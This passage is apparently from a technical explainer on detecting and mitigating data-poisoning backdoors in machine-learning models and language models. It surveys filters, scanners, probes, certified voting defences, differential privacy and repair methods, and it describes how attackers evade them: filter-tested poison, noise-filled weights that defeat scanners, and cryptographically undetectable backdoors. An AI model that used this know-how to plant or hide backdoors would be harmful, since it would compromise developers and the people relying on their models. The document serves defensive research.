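The same poisoning rate also means more poisoned text in a larger corpus. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 10 billion poisoned tokens, a hundred times as many as Hu and colleagues used. If the absolute amount matters most, as it does for gibberish backdoors, an attacker might need far less than 0.1%, but these experiments can't show how much less. Many developers also train on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether their backdoor would survive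 that stage.

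## Can poisoned data or a poisoned model be detected?

Post-training on clean data had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' most successful backdoor, so developers can't rely on later training to undo poisoning. They could instead search the training data, examine the finished model for a backdoor, or monitor the model while people use it.

The choice of detection method depends on what the defender has. A company that downloads a finished model usually can't see its training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out that most detection methods need a guess about the trigger's form, the poisoned training set, or labelled examples of the bad behaviour, any of which the defender may lack.

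### Searching the training data

The simplest method is to remove text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model gives a very low probability. In Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack, each poisoned document contained 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. No model can predict random tokens, so their perplexity would be around 200,000 or higher, whereas for fluent prose it is typically in the tens or lower. Dropping the documents with the highest perplexity would probably remove all the poison, along with some harmless pages such as parts lists.

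A perplexity filter works only if the poison reads badly. It would be unlikely to flag Hu and colleagues' most effective poison, which consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, or the short questions and answers in plain English that Graf and colleagues planted.

For labelled data, a defender can look at how a network represents each example. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following steps:

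1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each class, compute the features f(xᵢ) of every image and their average, m.
3. Find the direction v in which the features of that class vary most.
4. Give each image the outlier score τᵢ = ((f(xᵢ) − m) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The score is the squared distance between an image's features and the class average, measured only along v. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to some images of planes and labels them as birds. The network relies on the trigger to classify these images as birds, so its later layers amplify it, and the planes' features cluster away from those of the real birds. If the gap is large enough, v points roughly from the birds to the planes, and the planes get the highest scores. The method fails on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between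 images hide the trigger.

How large the gap has to be depends on the amount of poison. If poisoned images make up a fraction ε of the class and their average features lie a distance Δ from those of the clean images, they add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. This has to stand out against the natural variance, which is at most σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

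Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

At ε = 5%, Δ has to be about 11σ, and at 1% about 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary. Still, the method clearly gets weaker as the share of poison falls.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger to one class. In most runs, the removal step left no more than ten of these images. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network gave the attacker's label to 2.0% of triggered images, down from 74.2% before removal. An unpoisoned network made the same mistake on 1.2%.

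The defender must guess an upper limit for the number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, it removes 3,750 images in total, at least 3,500 of them clean. Accuracy on clean images still stayed at 92–93%. The method also worked when Tran and colleagues made the clean images in a class more varied by merging cats and dogs into a single class.

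Real attacks may use much less poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of computer code, where every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. Pretraining data is even harder to check because it has no class labels. Poison made up 0.00016% of Souly and colleagues' largest training set. If it made up that share of the examples in one class, the guarantee would require a gap of nearly 2,000σ.

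Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses similar information. The defender sorts the features of each class into two clusters and examines any class with a small, clearly separate one. In a poisoned class, that cluster may contain the images that got their label because of the trigger. The method needs the training data and its labels, and it assumes that the poisoned images form their own cluster. If only a few images are poisoned, the two clusters may instead reflect an ordinary difference, such as whether the photographs were taken indoors or outdoors.

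### How accurate does a filter have to be?

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The filter would flag about 247 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, and miss the other two or three poisoned documents.

The filter is poor at proving that somebody attacked the corpus. Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned, so an investigator who read 1,000 flagged documents would have a 78% chance of finding no poison. Counting the flags wouldn't help either. If the filter flags clean documents independently of each other, the total varies by about √(100,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or roughly 1,000, from one clean corpus to another, so 250 extra flags from poisoned documents wouldn't be noticeable.

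The filter is much better at stopping the attack. A developer who deletes everything it flags loses 1% of the corpus and keeps only two or three poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so even a filter that caught 60% of the poison would have been enough to stop it.

An attacker could respond by planting more documents, but would need 25,000 for 250 to get through. It would be easier to write drafts, test them on a similar filter, and plant only those that pass. The 99% figure is an average over poison written without regard to the filter. If the attacker writes all 250 documents in a style that passes, the filter may miss every one. Writing in such a style isn't always possible, as Graf and colleagues found when they rewrote their comments to get past filters that evaluate whole pages.

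### Examining the finished model

A defender who has only the model can try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. Li and colleagues list it among the defences that need the model's parameters and a small set of clean data. For each class c, the defender searches for a small patch that makes the model put clean images into that class. The search minimises

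average of L(x with the patch, c, w) over the clean images x + λ · (size of the patch)

where λ sets how strongly to penalise a large patch. Normally it takes a large patch to turn images of every kind into, say, speed-limit signs. If the model has a backdoor, a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough for the attacker's class. The defender compares the patches and flags a class whose patch is unusually small.

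This assumes the trigger is small and works on almost any image. A large or faint trigger, such as Chen and colleagues' sunglasses at low opacity, may not stand out. Language models are harder to search because they have no short list of classes to test, and tokens can't change gradually the way pixels can.

Trigger reconstruction works for text when the trigger is simple. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Masahiro Kaneko used a method called PICCOLO to suggest likely triggers for a poisoned language model. The model's responses showed which suggestions worked, and a second model learned the trigger rule from these results. If the rule required one or two strings, the second model learned it as easily as from perfectly labelled examples. For three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with more than eight it often failed. The difficulty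 was finding informative inputs, since a defender with perfect labels needed about as many examples as the attacker.

The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to match the original. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also set off the backdoors tested, and that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This makes a backdoor easier to detect, but blocking the string the search finds may not disable it.

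Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (2026) needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim. As Haselhorst and colleagues describe it, the scanner gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised and uses them to find possible triggers. It then checks how these triggers affect the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

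The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poison. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their method works differently. The defender takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and scores each prompt x by how much they still differ:

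s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖

Here hₗ and h′ₗ are the internal values of the suspect and the copy at layer l. Prompts that resemble the trigger also tend to get high scores. One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter, and less obsessive prompts about Harry Potter also scored above average. A defender who saw several of these near the top of the list could guess where to look for the trigger.

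Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups are at the top, the rankings scored 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, perhaps because few ordinary prompts resemble such a string. The test was somewhat favourable to the method because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups.

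They also tried to evade their own method by training a backdoored model to keep its internal values close to those of the public model. This didn't hide the backdoor without weakening it, but other kinds of evasion may work better. The method also produces a list that a person still has to interpret.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a scanner that examines a fine-tuned model's parameters without running the model. It identifies one of the trigger's tokens as the most likely candidate in the whole vocabulary. Khilar also found that an attacker can defeat the scanner by excluding the part of the model it examines from fine-tuning, then filling that part with suitable noise. The scanner then recovered the trigger in none of 16 cases, and the backdoor still worked every time in the eight models filled with noise. An attacker who only supplies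 data couldn't do this, because it requires control over the training procedure and the parameters.

### Monitoring the model in use

A defender who knows nothing about the trigger can look for it in the inputs while the model is in use. STRIP, published by Gao and colleagues in 2019, tests each image a classifier receives. It blends the image with several different clean images, each in a separate blend, and runs the model on every blend. The predictions for a normal image vary because the blends contain different things. If the image contains a trigger, the model may predict the attacker's class every time.

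The usual measure of this is entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one class and about 2.3 if it gives ten classes equal probabilities. STRIP averages the entropy over the blends and flags the image if the average is unusually low.

STRIP relies on the trigger surviving blending and overriding everything else in the picture, which a faint trigger may not do. A targeted attack such as feature collision has no separate trigger, so STRIP would probably miss it. The test also takes a lot of computation, since with ten blends the model runs eleven times for each image.

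The same idea could work for language models by changing the text around a suspected trigger, especially if the trigger works almost anywhere in the text. But a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code doesn't produce the same output every time, so the defender would need to recognise the harmful behaviour in many different outputs.

Monitoring a model's internal values avoids this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained in the same way as those in *Sleeper Agents*. They used a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the internal values. They fitted the probe on pairs of contrasting prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet its score separated inputs that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in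 LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99%, meaning a randomly chosen triggered input had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

That figure doesn't measure how many false alarms a working monitor would raise. If one request in a million contains a trigger and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of normal requests, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real trigger. An operator could still give flagged requests extra checks, but couldn't treat a flag as proof. The researchers also planted these backdoors by fine-tuning, and one from poisoned pretraining data might look different inside the model.

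*LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports almost perfect separation between prompts with known triggers and prompts without them, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The result shows that the model represents the trigger distinctly, but it doesn't show that a defender could find the trigger without already knowing it. The features that best detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the triggered behaviour.

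Some published tests of detection methods are too small to show much. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a method that compares the meaning of a model's answers with that of known safe answers and uses extra questions to check for consistency. The test used 40 responses from one model. Its backdoor made the model output the same hostile sentence, which almost any comparison of the outputs would have revealed.

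### Secrets that never appear in the training data

Most poisoned datasets contain the trigger next to the behaviour it should cause, so an investigator can look for strange strings that keep appearing with similar continuations. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can evade this search through indirect data poisoning. They made language models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that a model was trained on their data.

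Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching on images, and this method applies it to text. Bouaziz and colleagues searched for text that would push a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response. Since tokens can't change gradually, the researchers adjusted the probabilities of different tokens at each position and sampled the poison from those probabilities.

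They trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters and poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens. To test a model, they gave it the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret response was among its most probable next tokens. An unpoisoned model with a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens would rank a random token in its top 20 about 0.04% of the time. For the largest model, the probability of getting the observed result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This is very strong evidence that the model had trained on the poison, but making the secret tokens rank highly is a weaker effect than a backdoor that reliably produces a chosen output. Putting the secret directly into the data also worked better than this method.

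In this experiment, the poisoned texts were easy to detect, although the secret was not. The texts were jumbles of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated them all as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say that a perplexity filter would catch them too. They report an average perplexity of 8.6, which would be normal for fluent text under the usual definition. This figure may be the logarithm of the perplexity, which would then be about 5,400.

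They also inserted repeated copies of the same texts, which deduplication would reduce, and assumed that the attacker knows the target model's design and token list. They suggest that further work could make the poison harder to notice. If someone wrote fluent text with the same effect, searching the corpus for the trigger would fail, and a perplexity filter probably would too.

### Triggers made of ordinary text

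A trigger can be something ordinary rather than a strange string. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks in which the trigger is a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves differently when its instructions mention a certain year. Hu and colleagues' file path, which contained a company's name, was an ordinary trigger too.

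Such triggers are hard to find in the training data because many harmless documents contain the same words. Searching the finished model for a short fixed string may also fail if the trigger is a meaning rather than a particular phrase. A method such as Haselhorst and colleagues' may have an advantage, since many prompts related to a topic could reveal the backdoor. An ordinary trigger is also more likely to come up by accident, so testers or users might discover the backdoor before the attacker uses it.

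### Backdoors that no efficient method can find

Researchers often defeat each other's detectors, but this leaves open whether a perfect detector is possible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can't be detected by any method that runs in a reasonable time. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, without the bank noticing.

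One of their constructions uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message, but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. If part of an application is a valid signature of the rest, the classifier gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves as usual. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, even after reading all the parameters.

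This construction works with any classifier. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on the same assumption. But the proof of undetectability applies only to a defender who is limited to querying the model. Someone who inspects the parameters might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

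Their other main construction is undetectable even to a defender who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Normally, the gᵢ are drawn at random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The company instead secretly draws the gᵢ from a distribution that depends on a key. Adding the key to an input changes each gᵢ · x by approximately a whole number plus a half. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), this reverses the sign of every term and therefore the classifier's answer. Distinguishing these gᵢ from ones drawn normally would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers.

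Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept. Developers normally train every layer of a network, and it is an open question whether this backdoor would survive such training. They have a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption, but none for today's large language models.

The proof does not cover an attacker who controls only the training data. In the signature construction the attacker changes the model itself, and in the other construction the attacker chooses the random numbers used in training but leaves the data alone. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors made by data poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable", and cite spectral signatures as the reason. This judgement is informal, and spectral signatures work poorly when very little of the data is poisoned.

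*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* contains a proof about data poisoning, but it concerns a different task, reconstructing the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Kaneko shows that if an attacker can teach a model this rule using labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. So an attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

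Kaneko tested this with sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number at a secret position was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When the rule instead combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, in a way that is hard to learn, both sides' models did no better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the trigger rule affects training only through the labels, so it excludes poison optimised for a particular secret, which seems to include Bouaziz and colleagues' method. The defender also needs the model's parameters and a representative set of labelled examples, including inputs that set off the backdoor. A defender usually has no such inputs before an attack is discovered, and the proof provides no way to get them or to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

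## What limits the damage when poison goes undetected?

A developer who can't find the poison can still make it harder to plant, limit how much any one training item can change the model, or try to repair the model afterwards. Li and colleagues group defences against poisoning similarly, by whether they act before, during or after training.

### Controls on where the data comes from

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the code. If a dataset's publisher releases a checksum with every link, a developer can discard each image that has changed since the checksum was computed. This blocks the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, provided the publisher computes the checksum when it first collects the image. Some of COYO-700M's images were already on expired domains the day it was released, so checksums computed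 that day could have matched an attacker's replacements instead of the original images.

A provenance record lists where each item came from, who supplied it, when, and which programs have processed it since. If each party signs its entry, nobody can swap files between the publisher and the developer without invalidating a signature. After an attack, a developer who finds one poisoned item can use the record to look up everything else from the same account or website. But even an accurate record doesn't show whether an item was already poisoned at its source.

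Delayed snapshots work against timed edits. A copy of Wikipedia limited to text that had been up for at least a day would leave out most malicious edits, because volunteers would have undone them by then. The delay helps little on websites where nobody checks what others post, and not at all on a website the attacker owns.

For post-training data, a developer can restrict who contributes and how much. Sanderson and colleagues needed about 90 poisoned examples to plant their backdoor. If no contributor could supply more than ten, an attacker would need about nine accounts, and identity checks would make those harder to get. Pretraining on the open web doesn't restrict contributors this way. Someone who publishes lasting text on their own site can get past all four controls, because the crawler collects what the site's owner intended it to.

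### Clipping and trimming

In the earlier example, adding ten planted values of 100 to 990 genuine measurements raised the average from 0 to 1. Suppose the genuine values all lie between −3 and 3. Clipping replaces anything above 3 with 3 and anything below −3 with −3. The average is then (990 × 0 + 10 × 3) / 1,000 = 0.03, and it stays there even if the attacker plants values of a million.

Trimming instead drops the highest and lowest 1% of the values, ten at each end. This removes the planted 100s along with the ten lowest genuine values, and the average again moves by at most about 0.03. An attacker could plant values of 3, and some might survive the trimming, but they would do little harm.

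Both methods also lose genuine information in extreme values, the same trade-off as in Halder and colleagues' regression.

A developer training a neural network can clip gradients, shortening any example's gradient that is longer than some limit C to length C before averaging over the batch. With learning rate η and a batch of B examples, one example can then move the parameters by at most ηC/B in a single step. But over many steps, a backdoor's examples all move the parameters in roughly the same direction, and clean examples do little to reverse this, so the model can still learn the backdoor. Gradient clipping alone therefore puts no useful limit on what the finished model does.

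Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that some older methods come with a proof. Several of these guarantee a certain average accuracy, assuming that the clean training data and the test data come from the same distribution. An attacker can get one chosen input misclassified without violating such a guarantee. Levine and Feizi wanted a certified defence that covers individual predictions, with a proof that a given prediction can't change if at most a stated number of training items change.

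### Separate models that vote

Their method, partition aggregation, has three steps:

1. Compute a number from the contents of each training item and use it to assign the item to one of, say, 50 groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Give a new input to all 50 models and choose the class with the most votes.

Each training item's group depends only on that item, so adding or deleting one doesn't move the others to different groups. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order of examples and fixed random numbers. Adding or deleting one item then changes only one group, one model and at most one vote.

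Suppose 35 models vote for "stop sign", 10 for "speed limit" and 5 for other classes. At worst, each change to the data turns a vote for "stop sign" into one for "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 25 by two. After 12 changes the vote is 23 to 22, and "stop sign" still wins. A thirteenth could reverse the result. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, no k changes can alter the prediction as long as

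n₁ − n₂ ≥ 2k + 1

The proof holds however well the poison is designed, because it already allows for a single item controlling a whole model. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it deletes the old version and adds a new one that may be assigned to another group. A guarantee against 12 changes therefore covers 12 planted items but only six altered ones.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of additions or deletions at which half of all test images were still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

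| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

More models allow a bigger lead, but each learns from less data. The trade is worthwhile on digits, which are easy. On CIFAR-10, protection against nine planted images among 50,000 lowered accuracy to 70%, compared with 92–93% for Tran and colleagues' networks. Training all 50 models took only about 75 minutes on one GPU, because each trained on a fiftieth of the data, but every prediction requires running all 50.

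The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn features from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be split among them. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 wrong labels.

Defenses may have little room for improvement in the general case. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Partition aggregation would come within a constant factor of that limit if its models learned as efficiently as possible.

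*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended voting to models that write text. Guaranteeing each token separately doesn't work, because every token becomes part of the input for the next, so a guarantee for the tenth token no longer applies if the attacker can change the third. Requiring that no token changes can also be needlessly strict, since an answer that begins with "To" instead of "You" may be just as harmless.

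Ghitu and Wicker therefore also calculate how many changes it would take to produce a particular harmful output. In the vote of 35 to 10, 13 changes could make the runner-up win, but an output with no votes would need 18 to beat the original winner 18 to 17. In their experiments, they certified an agent's tool calls against changes to up to 0.5% of the post-training data. Voting also cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

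Researchers describe the time needed to run all the voting models as an open problem. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantee against poisoning. If all the models start from the same pretrained model, as they normally would, a backdoor in that model could corrupt every vote.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds randomness to limit how much each training record can influence the model. Researchers developed it to protect personal data. If a training method would produce much the same results with or without one person's record, the model can't reveal much about that person. For the same reason, one poisoned record can't change the model much.

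In the averaging example, values are clipped to between −3 and 3, so changing one of the 1,000 values moves the average by at most 6/1,000 = 0.006. Suppose we add random noise z to the average before publishing it, with a probability density proportional to exp(−|z|/0.06). Moving the average by 0.006 then changes the density of any published value by a factor of at most exp(0.006/0.06) = e^0.1, or about 1.11, so anyone who sees the result can barely tell whether the value changed.

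A randomised training method M has pure differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S)

Each item an attacker changes multiplies the probability of training a model in S by at most e^ε, so changing k items multiplies it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, that factor is about 2.7. If S contains all the models that misread a certain stop sign, and clean training produces such a model 1% of the time, ten poisoned items can raise the probability to at most about 2.7%. With 50 items the factor is about 148, which puts the bound above 100%, so the guarantee is no longer useful in this case.

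Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a similar limit for the attacker's average loss. If that loss is never negative, changing k items can reduce it by a factor of at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, an attacker who wants a tenfold reduction must change at least 24 items (ln(10)/0.1 ≈ 23.03). They also designed attacks on two simple kinds of private learner, which worked when they could poison enough items. These attacks did less damage than the proof allows, so either the real protection is stronger than the proven limit or better attacks exist.

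For neural networks, developers usually clip each example's gradient and add noise to the sum. This gives a weaker guarantee, called approximate differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Ma and colleagues show that when δ is above zero, a finite number of poisoned items might be enough to reduce the attacker's loss to zero, which is impossible under pure differential privacy.

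### Why neither guarantee is practical for pretraining

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Partition aggregation can guarantee an output against that many added documents only if the output wins by at least 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Their largest training set had 260 billion tokens, so each of 501 models would get about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the one they trained on the full set. The operator would also have to run all 501 models for every token of a reply.

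Pretraining with differential privacy is possible, but it takes far more computation and produces a less capable model. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google pretrained this way from the start. Training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of roughly 53 trillion tokens. Under the usual rule, a model of this size would be trained on 20 billion. The model still answered only 11% of the questions correctly in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size. Google says the model is about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

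The guarantee also covers very little poison. For a single sequence, ε is at most 2 and δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each further planted sequence multiplies the bound by e², or about 7.4, and adds another δ. By the general formula, the accumulated δ terms alone exceed 1 after 13 sequences, so the bound no longer rules out any outcome. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would fill about 410 sequences. Google's data mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately.

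Keeping the pure guarantee's factor at 2.7 for 410 sequences would require an ε of about 0.0024, and therefore far more noise. The noise in *VaultGemma* may well hinder real attacks more than the proof guarantees, as Ma and colleagues found with simpler learners, but testing this would require attacking such a model.

### Removing a backdoor from a finished model

Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic sign detector that were active only when the trigger was present. Fine-pruning, a repair method from 2018, removes neurons that clean inputs hardly use, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a version for one module of a model that takes images and text:

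1. Run clean examples through the model and record each neuron's average activity.
2. Remove the least active neurons, between 10% and 95% of them, taking as many as possible while performance on clean data stays within 2.5% of its original level.
3. Train the remaining parameters for two passes through 1,000 clean examples.

Clean fine-tuning is the last step on its own.

How well these methods work depends heavily on the set-up. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) used the same fine-tuning settings on two groups of image classifiers, with similar 18-layer networks and the same type of trigger. The attack success rate fell to 5% or less in all 11 networks of one group but in only one of eight in the other.

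They also ran the repairs on networks that had trained on almost no poison, to measure how much harm a repair does when there is nothing to remove. Fine-pruning reduced accuracy by 3.79 percentage points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.28 points with all of it. Another method, which looks for examples that a network learns unusually fast and makes the network unlearn them, destroyed 41 of 50 clean networks. A developer who repairs every model as a precaution could therefore damage models that were never poisoned. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) also concludes that successful removal depends on having enough suitable clean data.

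Clean fine-tuning gives uneven results on language models too. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites a case where it completely removed a backdoor triggered by headlines about future events, but warns that it doesn't protect against every attack. For *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), Kim, Lampos and Drayson planted six backdoors in each of two open models with 4 billion parameters and compared several repairs. The table gives average attack success rates.

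| Repair | Trigger known? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning that keeps neighbouring layers similar (CROW) | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuning on normal answers to prompts with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Editing the parameters (NEEDLE) | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The results behind the average for clean fine-tuning varied widely between backdoors, with a standard deviation of more than 40 percentage points. CROW did well on Gemma, but the model lost nearly 15% of its performance on standard tests, and harmful answers rose by about 20 percentage points.

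NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' own method, compares the model's average internal values with and without the trigger. The difference gives a direction b, scaled to length 1. In its simplest form, the method replaces a layer's output matrix W with

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Since bᵀW′ = 0, the layer can no longer add anything in the direction b. For one backdoor in Gemma, this edit also raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, because b overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse requests. Preserving four of those directions reduced the increase to 6 points. The method was least effective against backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests, where up to 15.5% of attacks still worked.

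The comparison strongly favours defenders who already know the trigger, but finding it is the harder problem. The attackers also did not try to resist the repairs.

### Attackers who know the defence

*Lethe* describes a repair method that dilutes a backdoor by merging a clean model's parameters into the suspect model. In the paper's test, an attacker who anticipated the repair subtracted a clean model's parameters beforehand to cancel the effect. The repair still reduced attack success from 99.70% to 8.59%.

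*Plato's Form* (2026) reports a similar test of a method that identifies and suppresses the components behind a backdoor. The attacker strengthened the backdoor in advance so that some of it would survive. Strengthening it by a factor of 1.5 cut the model's accuracy on clean inputs to 48.3%, compared with 91% for a clean model, and a factor of 2 made the output incoherent. With milder strengthening, the backdoor didn't survive the repair.

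In both cases the defence's designers also chose the attack, and they tried only one basic strategy. Researchers with an incentive to beat defences have had more success. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 existing attacks on image classifiers against 17 defences. Pruning and fine-tuning easily weakened even attacks with invisible triggers, because those backdoors relied on a few prominent neurons. The researchers then built an attack that spreads the backdoor across the network by repeatedly pruning such neurons while planting it. It withstood four pruning methods and five fine-tuning methods better than any of the 12 older attacks. It requires control of the training process, so someone who only publishes poisoned web pages couldn't use it.

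A backdoor can also be in a part of the model that the repair barely changes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two repairs on a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and neither removed it reliably. One seemed to work on a Qwen model, but perhaps only because it had damaged the model's output overall.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a backdoor in a retriever, the component that picks documents for a search agent. After fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples, with or without pruning, the trigger still lowered the agent's score on one question-answering test by about 29 to 30 points. The researchers also planted a second backdoor and then removed it, hoping this would remove the original too, but it completely removed only the second one.

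These repairs can work poorly even when the attacker only poisons the data and does not control training. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) uses a language model to write poisoned examples with natural-sounding triggers. CROW and another removal method did poorly when the backdoor made a model give biased recommendations or false information, because such answers have no fixed wording to suppress.

A backdoor may remain after a repair even if the attack success rate is low. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that attackers could reactivate backdoors in repaired models, and that one attack required only sending queries. Later fine-tuning by an unsuspecting user may also reactivate a backdoor.

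### Unlearning and retraining

A developer who has identified the poisoned items can also use unlearning, which adjusts the finished model to approximate one trained without them. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers and found that success varied widely with the type of attack and the set-up. One method preserved accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but not when removing 5,000. An attacker can also target the unlearning process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison designed to take a lot of time and computation to remove.

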